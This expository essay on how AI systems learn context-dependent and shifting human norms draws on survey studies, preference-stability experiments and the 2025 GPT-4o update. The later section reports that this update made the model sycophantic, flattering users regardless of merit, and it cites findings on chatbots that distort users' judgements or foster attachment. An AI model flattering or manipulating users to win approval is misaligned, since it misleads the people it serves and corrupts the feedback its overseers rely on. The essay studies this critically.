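The Global Study of Everyday Norms provides the broadest evidence on how much situations matter. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports this survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The researchers combined 15 behaviours, such as laughing, arguing, kissing and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, including a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Each participant rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale,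 coded from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

### Situations matter more than societies

People all over the world find it inappropriate to listen to music on headphones at a funeral but appropriate while walking down the street, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025). In the worldwide averages, a behaviour's appropriateness rating in a given situation could be up to about 2 points above or below that behaviour's own average. The overall averages of the 71 societies in the main analysis differed much less, ranging from roughly -1 to 0.5. Averaging over 150 combinations of behaviour and situation hides some of the differences between societies, but Eriksson and colleagues also found that different societies ranked the combinations similarly from least to most appropriate.

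The societies differed partly because of their moral priorities. The survey asked people to choose between wrongs, such as causing another person pain or being disloyal to their own kin. Societies scored higher if their members put protecting individuals before loyalty, authority and purity. The scores ran from -1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point was associated with ratings 0.28 higher on average. For an average combination, this predicts a rating about 0.9 points higher in Sweden than in Ethiopia (3.2 × 0.28).

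However, a system that moves to another country can't adjust just by adding or subtracting a constant, because societies with higher scores were more permissive overall but stricter about behaviour that disturbs others. For example, *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the research team's account of the project, reports that societies with stricter norms about talking at the movies have looser norms about laughing in the park.

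The researchers also asked people what main reason someone would have for disapproving of a behaviour. People mostly agreed that kissing in a job interview is vulgar, laughing out loud in a library is inconsiderate, and reading a newspaper at the movies lacks sense. Vulgarity depended least on the situation. The behaviour alone accounted for 91% of the variation in how often people called a behaviour in a given situation vulgar, but only 40% of the variation for inconsiderateness and 21% for lacking sense. If the same holds for jokes, an assistant can avoid obscene ones while knowing little about the situation, but needs to know a lot about it to judge whether a harmless joke will disturb people.

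These ratings are a limited guide for machines. The participants were 27 years old on average and mostly students, and they judged the behaviour of people, not AI systems. The published analysis covers only places and occasions. The survey also asked about features of the people involved, such as the gender of the person acting, but the researchers left those results for a later report. The people present can matter too, as some of Cobot's users in LambdaMOO had different preferences depending on who else was there.

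### How missing context looks like change

Suppose a hotel uses a joking assistant to welcome guests to its function room, which hosts parties and funerals. A joke earns +1 at a party and -1 at a funeral, and the assistant has no record of which event is taking place. Let pₜ(c) be the share of occasions at time t on which context c occurs, and r(c) the reward for a joke in that context. The average reward for joking at time t is then

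Rₜ = Σ pₜ(c) × r(c)

where the sum runs over all contexts. In spring, 90% of the occasions are parties, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-1) = 0.8. In autumn only 40% are parties, and the average falls to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (-1) = -0.2. Nobody has changed their mind about jokes at either kind of event, but the assistant's records suggest that its guests have turned against its humour.

A real change of taste could produce the same records. Suppose parties still make up 90% of occasions in autumn, but only four in nine party guests now like the jokes. The average reward at a party is then 4/9 - 5/9 = -1/9, and the overall average is again 0.9 × (-1/9) - 0.1 = -0.2. In both cases 40% of the jokes earn +1 and 60% earn -1, so the hotel can't tell from these counts which change has taken place. It could learn more by grouping the reactions by event, because guests at the same event will still agree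 if the mix of events has changed, whereas guests at the same party will disagree if taste at parties has changed.

If the rewards in each context can change as well, the difference between two times splits into two parts:

R₂ - R₁ = Σ [p₂(c) - p₁(c)] × r₁(c) + Σ p₂(c) × [r₂(c) - r₁(c)]

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of contexts, and the second is the effect of people judging the same context differently. In the funeral example, the first sum is -0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (-1) = -1 and the second is 0. An assistant that can't observe the context can observe only the total of the two sums.

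Following the total more closely doesn't solve the problem. If a plain greeting earns 0, an assistant without context does best by always joking while most occasions are parties and never joking otherwise. This earns 0.8 per occasion in spring and 0 in autumn. An assistant that recognises a funeral would joke only at parties and earn 0.9 in spring and 0.4 in autumn.

The assistant without context also has to learn that its rewards have changed. If it uses Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, its estimate for joking starts at 0.8 and takes 16 autumn jokes on average to fall below zero. By then, it will have told about ten of those jokes at funerals. Once it stops joking, it gets no reactions to jokes, so it won't notice when parties become common again unless it occasionally tells a joke.

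### What it costs to add context

The obvious remedy is to include the type of event in the state. The assistant then keeps separate estimates for jokes at parties and at funerals. A change in how often each event occurs affects neither estimate, so the policy remains correct.

This works only if the assistant can observe the context and its designers know which features to record. The open research questions Lindner and El-Assady list include how to choose these features and how a system can learn reliably from feedback in new contexts.

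The assistant also needs enough feedback for each combination of behaviour and context, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Fifteen behaviours in ten situations and 90 societies make 13,500 combinations. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports that the Global Study collected a median of 54 ratings per combination. Even so, about a fifth of the variation between societies in the average ratings was noise from asking a limited number of people. Halving the typical error of an average would take four times as many ratings.

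Systems that learn from ordinary use get much less data. If Cobot's 3,171 rewarded or punished actions were spread evenly over the Global Study's 150 combinations, there would be about 21 for each, even without distinguishing between users. Twenty yes-or-no features are enough to define more than a million possible situations, most of which will never receive any feedback.

Rare and sensitive situations are the hardest to learn about from feedback. If guests react to one joke in twenty, as Cobot's users did to its actions, the hotel's assistant would have to tell 1,080 jokes at funerals to collect 54 reactions. Asking people in advance what they consider appropriate would be better. A developer could also start from a language model's estimates. Such estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average human ratings of 555 scenarios in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting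 Everyday Social Norms* (2025), although language models greatly understate differences between societies.

Another way to reduce the data needed is to learn why people disapprove. Eriksson and colleagues found that the more and less individualistic halves of the societies agreed closely on which combinations raise which concerns, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.96. A system could therefore learn the three concerns once for all 150 combinations, which takes 450 numbers. For each society, it would then need only a baseline and a weight for each concern, or 360 numbers for all 90 societies. That makes 810 numbers instead of 13,500, with some loss of accuracy.

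The share of people who named inconsiderateness or lack of sense as a concern accounted for 89% of the variation in how a behaviour's worldwide rating changed between situations. But people who already know that laughing at a funeral is wrong may think of a reason only when asked for one in a survey, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the concerns produce the norms. This matters when a system has to act in a situation for which it has no feedback.

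### Convention or concern?

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* argues that appropriateness inherently depends on context. People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from one that handles customer complaints. On this account, people decide what to do by recognising what kind of situation they are in and what their role is, then doing what someone like them usually does there, much as a language model continues a text. They don't calculate which action will bring the most reward. Other people's approval and disapproval maintain these patterns and teach them to newcomers.

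If this is right, a system has to learn what a particular community does and sanctions in each kind of situation. It can't learn the social value of a joke once and then adjust it for the occasion, because a joke has no social value of its own. Experience in one community may mislead the system in another, because conventions can differ even where the circumstances are the same. For example, some countries drive on the left and others on the right, with no better reason for one choice than for the other.

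The Global Study's results are a serious objection to giving convention such a large role. If norms were mostly arbitrary, 90 societies should not agree so closely about funerals, libraries and job interviews. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival account, the Moral Flavours Model. It derives a norm from how much moral concern a behaviour evokes, the type of concern, and how sensitive the society is to that type. The model predicted 76% of the variation in norms about 19 morally contentious behaviours across 42 societies. Under this account, a system that has learned that loud laughter disturbs people in a library could infer that it also disturbs people in a quiet train carriage, even without any feedback from that setting.

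Defenders of the convention account can reply that communities facing similar problems may settle on similar conventions. The Global Study also offers some evidence that people learn norms from what others usually do. The more common people thought a behaviour was in a given situation, the more appropriate they rated it there, with a correlation of 0.84. This could mean that people approve of what is common, or that they more often do what others approve of.

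People in more individualistic societies judged behaviour that lacks sense more harshly, but this difference almost disappeared after adjusting for how common each behaviour was in each situation. The differences over vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour remained. So people may object to reading a newspaper at the movies mainly because hardly anyone does it, but rarity doesn't fully explain their objections to disturbing others.

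The two accounts may each be right about different norms. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews note that existing theories already appeal to several psychological mechanisms, from reinforcement learning to adaptations specific to norms, and they propose a framework that allows for more than one. For the hotel's assistant, concern for the bereaved is probably enough to rule out most jokes at a funeral anywhere. But whether the guests expect a funny story about the deceased depends on local custom, which the assistant has to learn from them. A developer can test how well the concerns generalise to new situations by withholding the feedback from some situations and checking how well the system predicts it from the rest.

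### Future norms are not part of the present context

Even a complete description of the present situation would not include next year's norms. A feature such as "funeral" is useful because the system has already received feedback at other funerals. Suppose the assistant in the staff chat also records whether the company has announced redundancies. The record is "no" every day until the first announcement, so the earlier feedback can't show whether workload jokes will earn +1 or -1 afterwards. The feature helps the assistant only once people have reacted to some jokes under the new conditions.

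The assistant could instead extrapolate a trend. If 80% of reactions to workload jokes were favourable in January, 70% in February and 60% in March, it might expect 50% in April. But approval could also level off or recover, and the assistant can choose between these forecasts only by assuming something about how norms change. Even Eriksson and colleagues, who compared their ratings with a survey from twenty years earlier, could not tell whether norms had shifted gradually, recently or back and forth.

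Knowing people's concerns would help in some cases. An assistant that understands that jokes about workload can hurt people who fear for their jobs could stop making such jokes as soon as it reads the announcement. But the weight people give each concern can change too, and not always in the direction a theory predicts. Eriksson and colleagues expected norms about vulgar behaviour to loosen over those twenty years, but the norms became stricter.

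## When a person's judgement changes, is it a change of mind or noise?

A community's norms shift when enough of its members change their minds. But people can also answer the same question differently on two occasions without changing their minds, because they are tired, distracted, or torn between two options that seem about equally good. A learning system should follow real changes of mind and average out the noise, but it may receive the same data in both cases.

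Suppose a colleague chooses between the same joke and the same plain reply six times over several weeks. The record might be joke, joke, joke, plain, plain, plain, or it might be joke, plain, plain, joke, plain, joke. Each option wins three times in both records, so only the order distinguishes them. The order suggests a change of mind in the first record and indecision in the second. This is weak evidence, though, because if someone who chooses by tossing a coin happens to pick each option three times, there is still a one in ten chance that the answers will form two unbroken runs.

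### How often do people change their answers?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of children, years of life to be gained, and drinking before the diagnosis. People judged 60 pairs per session in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 completed all five.

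Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the positions of the patients so that people would not recognise these pairs. They calculated each person's response stability, the share of times the person chose the patient they usually chose for that pair. Someone who chose Patient A eight times out of ten has a response stability of 80% and a response instability of 20%.

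Response stability can't fall below 50%, and pure guessing usually scores higher. Someone who answers by tossing a coin on six occasions will probably get one side more often than the other, and their response stability will average about 66%. Guessing therefore produces a response instability of about 34% for a person who completed three sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were evenly balanced. For the hardest pairs, they departed from their usual answer more than half as often as they would have by guessing.

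An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), asked participants about the same six pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time for pairs on which almost everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time for controversial pairs. Only five people never changed an answer.

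Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers change. After each choice, people saw a window where they could confirm it or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one controversial pair, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer.

A better explanation is that some choices were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to estimate how much weight each person gave to each feature, then added up the weights to get a priority score for each patient. The closer the two patients' scores were, the more often the person changed their answer. That person may have considered the two patients equally deserving, in which case they could choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday while following the same rule.

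Indifference between a joke and a plain reply is harmless because either will do, but indifference about which patient should get a kidney is not, because the outcome matters to the patients. Close calls also make learning harder, because the questions that are most informative about where a person draws the line between two options are also the ones people answer least consistently.

### Changing answers and changing rules

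A person can change some answers while still deciding in the same way. To find out whether people changed how they decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's answers from each session. These models weigh the patients' features and predict which patient the person would choose. The researchers then compared the predictions of models from different sessions on 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the agreement between two models, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

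model stability = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, the model stability is (0.8 - 0.5) / (1 - 0.5) = 0.6. Two models that always agree score 1.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions increased, with a correlation of -0.12. This is better evidence of real change than response instability is, because noise doesn't depend on how much time has passed. A colleague whose probability of picking the joke stays at 70% will give two different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether the answers are a day or a year apart. The correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation, though, so the change was either small or limited to some of the participants.

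Two models of the same person can also disagree because 60 answers are too few to estimate the person's rule precisely. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to separate sessions from the same simulated person agreed on 88.6% of pairs, compared with 79.6% for real participants. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions might therefore have appeared even if nobody had changed.

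Keswani and colleagues divided their participants into four groups by splitting them at the median of response stability and at the median of model stability. For each group, they examined how many features people relied on and how the weights changed from session to session:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models of the sessions | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | By few features at first, and fewer later |
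| More stable | Less stable | 49 | By more features at first, and fewer later |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | By many features throughout, with little change |
| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | By many features throughout, with shifting weights |

The researchers suggest that people in the first two groups increasingly relied on the feature they considered most important. The 55 people with less stable answers but more stable models seem to have kept the same complicated rule, under which the two options in a pair were often nearly tied. The 153 people who were less stable on both measures may have changed their priorities, judged each pair from scratch, or answered partly at random.

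Random answering could explain much of the pattern in this last group. A model fitted to random answers will give some weight to many features by chance, and to different ones each time. The labels are also relative, because a split at the median puts about half of the participants in the less stable category however consistent everyone is.

### What instability costs

To find out how instability affects AI systems that learn from people's choices, Keswani and colleagues trained several models to predict those choices. One was a small neural network, trained separately for each person using the Bradley-Terry formula. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was less stable on both measures than for the group that was more stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on answers pooled from all participants. The gap was only 5 points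 for GPT-2, but it made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups.

These gaps don't show that people changed their minds, because noise also limits how well any model can predict. If someone gives their usual answer 80% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will be wrong 20% of the time.

A more telling test is whether errors become more common as time passes. The researchers trained a network on one session of a person's answers and tested it on the sessions that followed. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session, and the rise narrowly missed significance for the second. In their regressions, each doubling of the number of questions added between 0.2 and 1.6 percentage points to this group's error rate, depending on the training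 session. Over two weeks, the effect of time was much smaller than the difference between stable and unstable people.

### Reflection or fatigue?

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in judgement, such as those that result from reflection or experience, from arbitrary ones due to fatigue, lapses of attention or cognitive biases. A system should follow only the legitimate changes. The two kinds are hard to tell apart, as in the case of the people who came to weigh fewer features.

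The researchers measured this narrowing with the entropy of each person's weights:

H = -Σ wₖ ln wₖ

Here wₖ is feature k's share of the total importance. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the importance and about 2.08 if all eight are equally important. Entropy fell over the sessions in both groups with more stable answers.

A participant might at first consider the patients' children, waiting time, drinking and years of life to be gained, but by the fifth session look almost only at the years of life. They may be mentally tired and saving effort, in which case a system should learn from their earlier answers, when they considered all four factors. But making hundreds of choices may instead have helped them work out what they care about, and then the later answers are the better guide.

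A person's choices alone can't show whether they changed their mind, because a tired person and a thoughtful one could give exactly the same 300 answers. The answers show which features a person weighed, but not why they stopped weighing the others. Knowing that a change lasted doesn't help much either, because arbitrary changes can also last. For example, a participant who gets bored with the study may answer carelessly in every later session.

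The choice of learning method depends on the answer. Recency weighting suits legitimate changes, whereas methods designed for noisy labels suit arbitrary ones.

Timing could provide some of the missing evidence. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were 45 hours apart on average, so ordinary tiredness should have worn off between them. If people weigh fewer features towards the end of each session and more again at the start of the next, fatigue is the likely cause. If they start each session with the simpler rule, they have either settled on it or lost interest in the study. Paying people more for careful answers might separate these two cases, because bored people should then consider the other features again.

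Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. An explanation such as "I decided that past crimes shouldn't count" suggests reflection, while "I stopped reading the whole list" suggests fatigue. They asked participants about their strategies only once, at the end of the fifth session, so the answers can't show how people's reasons changed. Participants' accounts also differed from what their choices implied, as those in the two groups with more stable answers relied on few features but reported that more mattered.

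The reasons people give after a choice may not be about the choice they made. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the rejected response as their choice. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many praised the response they had rejected. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, also found that reasons did not easily explain why people's moral judgements had changed.

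A person's stated reason for changing a judgement is more convincing if it predicts their later judgements. For example, someone who says that past crimes no longer count should also ignore them when judging new pairs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) propose similar checks in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They argue that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and when the question is reworded, to predict the person's actual choices, and to fit their related attitudes.

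Researchers could also show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by. If someone stands by the later answer and can explain what they had overlooked, the change is probably legitimate. If a system had influenced that person, researchers would also have to decide whose judgement should count.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

A person whose behaviour changes is not always harder to learn from. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated people whose behaviour is settled and people who are still learning what their actions lead to. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes a person's behaviour and infers what that person wants, on both groups.

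In the simplest example, a person can take one of two actions. One usually yields an apple and the other a banana, but sometimes the fruits are swapped. The algorithm has to infer which fruit the person prefers. Suppose swaps are so common that each action yields each fruit half the time. A person who has already learned this has no reason to favour either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer.

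A learner doesn't yet know what the actions do. If their first action yields an apple, someone who prefers apples will tend to repeat it, while someone who prefers bananas will tend to switch. Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1, the other is worth -1, and the learner values the untried action at 0. If people choose each action in proportion to the exponential of its estimated value, the apple lover repeats the action with probability 73% (e / (e + 1)) and the banana lover with probability 27%. If an observer initially thought both preferences equally likely and then sees the learner repeat the action, they can be 73% confident that the learner prefers apples.

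So the learner's changing behaviour provides information that a settled person's behaviour doesn't. This advantage disappears when swaps are rare, because a settled person then chooses the action that yields their favourite fruit.

The algorithm must also account for the person's learning. Giles and Chan tested this in a simulated grid with 25 possible sets of preferences, so the correct set started with a probability of 4%. This probability barely rose when the algorithm treated a learner as someone who had finished learning. The algorithm did much better when it modelled the person as still learning, even if its model of how they learned was somewhat wrong. A designer who treats all inconsistency as noise may therefore discard the most informative part of the data.

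All of these people were simulated, and their preferences stayed fixed while their knowledge of the world changed. A person's judgement may therefore change because they have learned something, which is neither noise nor a change in what they want. For example, a colleague who has always wanted quick answers may reward the joking assistant's long jokes at first, then stop after discovering that they make the answer slower to find.

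### From kidneys to chatbots

In the kidney studies, laypeople made hypothetical moral choices over a period of days. Doctors responsible for real patients might answer more consistently, and people may react differently to a machine's social behaviour than to a question of life and death.

The closest comparison for chatbots is a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). People compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again. They preferred the same response in 68% of cases. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

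This 68% measures how often two answers match, so it is not directly comparable with response stability. If a person picks their usual option with probability p each time, two answers match with probability p² + (1 - p)². This equals 68% when p is 80%, which is roughly the response stability that Keswani and colleagues found for their hardest pairs. The comparison is approximate, partly because people could also call the two responses about equally good.

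People can judge chatbots inconsistently even when they have had no time to change their minds. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk with four language models, then rate and rank them. The highest-rated model also ranked first in only 68.8% of cases. Consistency also depends on the type of judgement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people gave highly consistent answers after a substantial delay when they judged how similar two AI responses were, a task that asked them to describe the responses without saying which one they liked.

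Ghafouri and colleagues examined an earlier set of ratings called PRISM, in which some people had unknowingly rated the same exchange more than once. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers classified 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, and in 14 the person had made one up on the spot. Because they selected these cases for their large differences, the proportions don't show how common such ratings are overall.

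Developers can't always assume that noise will cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests to an AI were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. A developer who removes unstable answers may therefore change which views the system learns.

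### From days to years

Over longer periods, people's general wishes for AI seem fairly stable. Kirk and colleagues showed 530 people the descriptions they had given in 2023 of how they wanted an AI to behave. About 22 months had passed, and 92% agreed that their statements still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

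However, 46.8% edited their statements when they had the chance. Some edits added exceptions or made a rule depend on the situation, which looks more like reflection than noise. The 92% may also overstate stability, since the people in Wu's experiment readily accepted choices they had not made.

*Tailored to you* (2026) had people rate a chatbot over several sessions, which is closer to measuring reactions to particular behaviour than collecting statements about AI in general. On average, their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change over the sessions, although they came to see the chatbot as more competent. But the average could stay the same even if individuals changed their judgements in opposite directions.

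Sociologists have studied the same problem with surveys that question the same people repeatedly over years. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) contrast two explanations for changing answers: either people have a fixed baseline and temporary influences push their answers away from it, or they update their views and keep the new ones. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by asking the same question three times. If people have a fixed baseline, their first answer should predict their third about as well as their second does, whereas if they update, the second should predict it better.

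Vaisey and Kiley found that most answers to more than 500 questions from the US General Social Survey fitted the fixed baseline better. But *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that this conclusion rests on short-running surveys, and longer-running ones increasingly show attitudes changing after major life transitions. These surveys measure social attitudes, so they can't show how long someone will keep enjoying a chatbot's jokes.

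The developer of the joking assistant could easily apply the same logic. Suppose 100 employees compare the same joke with the same plain reply twice within a week in January, and 24 switch preference. We would then expect about 24 to switch from noise alone. If 40 have switched between January and June, noise can't easily account for the extra 16, and the developer should ask the employees who switched what has changed.

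## Does approval in the moment predict approval later?

Unlike the employees in that example, who judge the same joke twice, months apart, chatbot users usually rate a reply only once, moments after reading it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users who had tried the update beforehand liked it, but on 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right.

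### The GPT-4o update

In its first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI combines reward signals for whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier conversations.

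OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It gave no weights, but made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply at 0.7 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the thumbs signal, the total reward is

total = (1 - w) × main + w × thumbs

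The frank reply scores higher at w = 0.3 (0.67 to 0.62), but the flattering reply scores higher at w = 0.5 (0.70 to 0.65). The ranking flips at w = 0.4, so several small changes can together move a model past that point even if none would alone. OpenAI reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually.

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, with generally good results. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between responses and usage patterns. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

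*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred the responses of this version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language.

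Users complained as soon as OpenAI released HH. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version had problems too; Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic.

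OpenAI knows what it added to the training, what its tests showed and what its testers told it, but it is less sure what caused the shift. It called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. Training the same update again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two models would test this directly, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in either of its accounts.

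### What a first reaction leaves out

A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply just after reading it, before they have acted on any advice in it. Their reaction to a compliment can weaken as the chatbot repeats it (habituation), and they can't tell from one reply how the chatbot responds to bad ideas.

Suppose half of a user's business ideas are good. If a chatbot praises 90% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, the probability that a praised idea is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 82%. If it praises every idea, the probability stays at 50%, so the praise gives the user no information about whether an idea is good. The first compliment looks the same in both cases, and users discover the difference only when the chatbot praises something they know is bad. After the April update, for example, one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied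 that the idea had potential.

Acting on advice can change people's ratings as well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real conversations with the potential to disempower users, for instance by distorting their judgements or actions, received a larger share of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The share was lower where there were signs that such a distortion had already affected what the user valued or did, and these users often expressed regret.

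The April episode fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The people who complained may not have taken part in the A/B test. The test also covered more than first reactions, since OpenAI looked at whether users came back.

### Too warm in April, too cold in August

A few months later, users complained about the opposite problem. On 6 and 7 August 2025, OpenAI made its new model GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them described GPT-5 as cold, and some felt that they had lost a friend. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o.

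OpenAI had already relented by 8 August, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. According to Futurism's *To the Curb*, it restored GPT-4o for paying customers less than a day after the outcry, and Altman promised to make GPT-5 warmer but less annoying than GPT-4o. OpenAI soon released a "warmer and friendlier" GPT-5. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that the model was to use phrases such as "good question" more often, and that OpenAI's internal tests found no increase in flattery. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that this change also met with a backlash.

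On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because a "subset" of paying users preferred its warmth and needed time to adapt their work, and that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure is a poor measure of how many people liked the model, because only paying customers could use it and they had to select it themselves. ChatGPT also has hundreds of millions of users, so 0.1% is still a large group. Three days before the retirement, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them were trying to build their own versions.

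Users may have changed their minds between April and August, but the two waves of complaints could also have come from different people. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts, which are too few to show what most users thought. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work.

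Many users objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model without warning, a complaint unrelated to tone. In a larger collection of about 57,000 posts, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found slightly more posts about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness than about experiences with GPT-4o. So someone could have joined the protest without liking GPT-4o any more than before.

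The complaints could also have come from people whose tastes never changed. People complained about HH in April, and OpenAI had already removed it from the GPT-4o they missed in August. A person who likes moderate warmth could consistently find HH too warm and GPT-5 too cold.

OpenAI would have to follow the same people over time to decide between these explanations. It could take a random sample of users and ask them in April, August and December to compare the same replies from HH, the earlier GPT-4o and GPT-5, without saying which model wrote each one. If opinion changed, individuals' choices would shift between dates. If different users complained each time, individuals' choices would stay the same, but those who complained in April would prefer cooler replies than those who complained in August. If most people like moderate warmth, they would reject both extremes every time. Public posts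 can't replace such a sample because satisfied users have little reason to post.

### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's reactions to a "relationship-seeking" chatbot change with use. Such a chatbot jokes, displays emotions, claims to have had personal experiences and shows an interest in the relationship. To control these traits, the researchers added a steering vector, a learned set of numbers, to the internal activations of the language model Llama 3.1 70B. They created five versions of the chatbot, with vector strengths of -1 (cold and formal), -0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 (very warm).

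In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one randomly chosen version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A second trial, with 1,506 other people, consisted of one session and a follow-up survey about a month later.

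After each conversation in the main trial, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. Every week they also answered questions about attachment, such as how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones:

| Measure | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points | Warm versions' lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
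| Helpful | 0.2 points, not significant | Difference stayed about the same |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, faster for warmer ones |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, faster for warmer ones |

Testing the chatbots in a single session would have overestimated how much more engaging people found the warm ones. The lead in the first session was about one and a half times the average lead over the month. It shrank by around 0.36 points per session, about equally because people tired of the warm versions and because they grew to like the cold ones. The warm versions were still ahead after twenty sessions, so first-session ratings correctly predicted which versions people would prefer. If the trend continued in a straight line, the lead would disappear after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended too early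 to test this.

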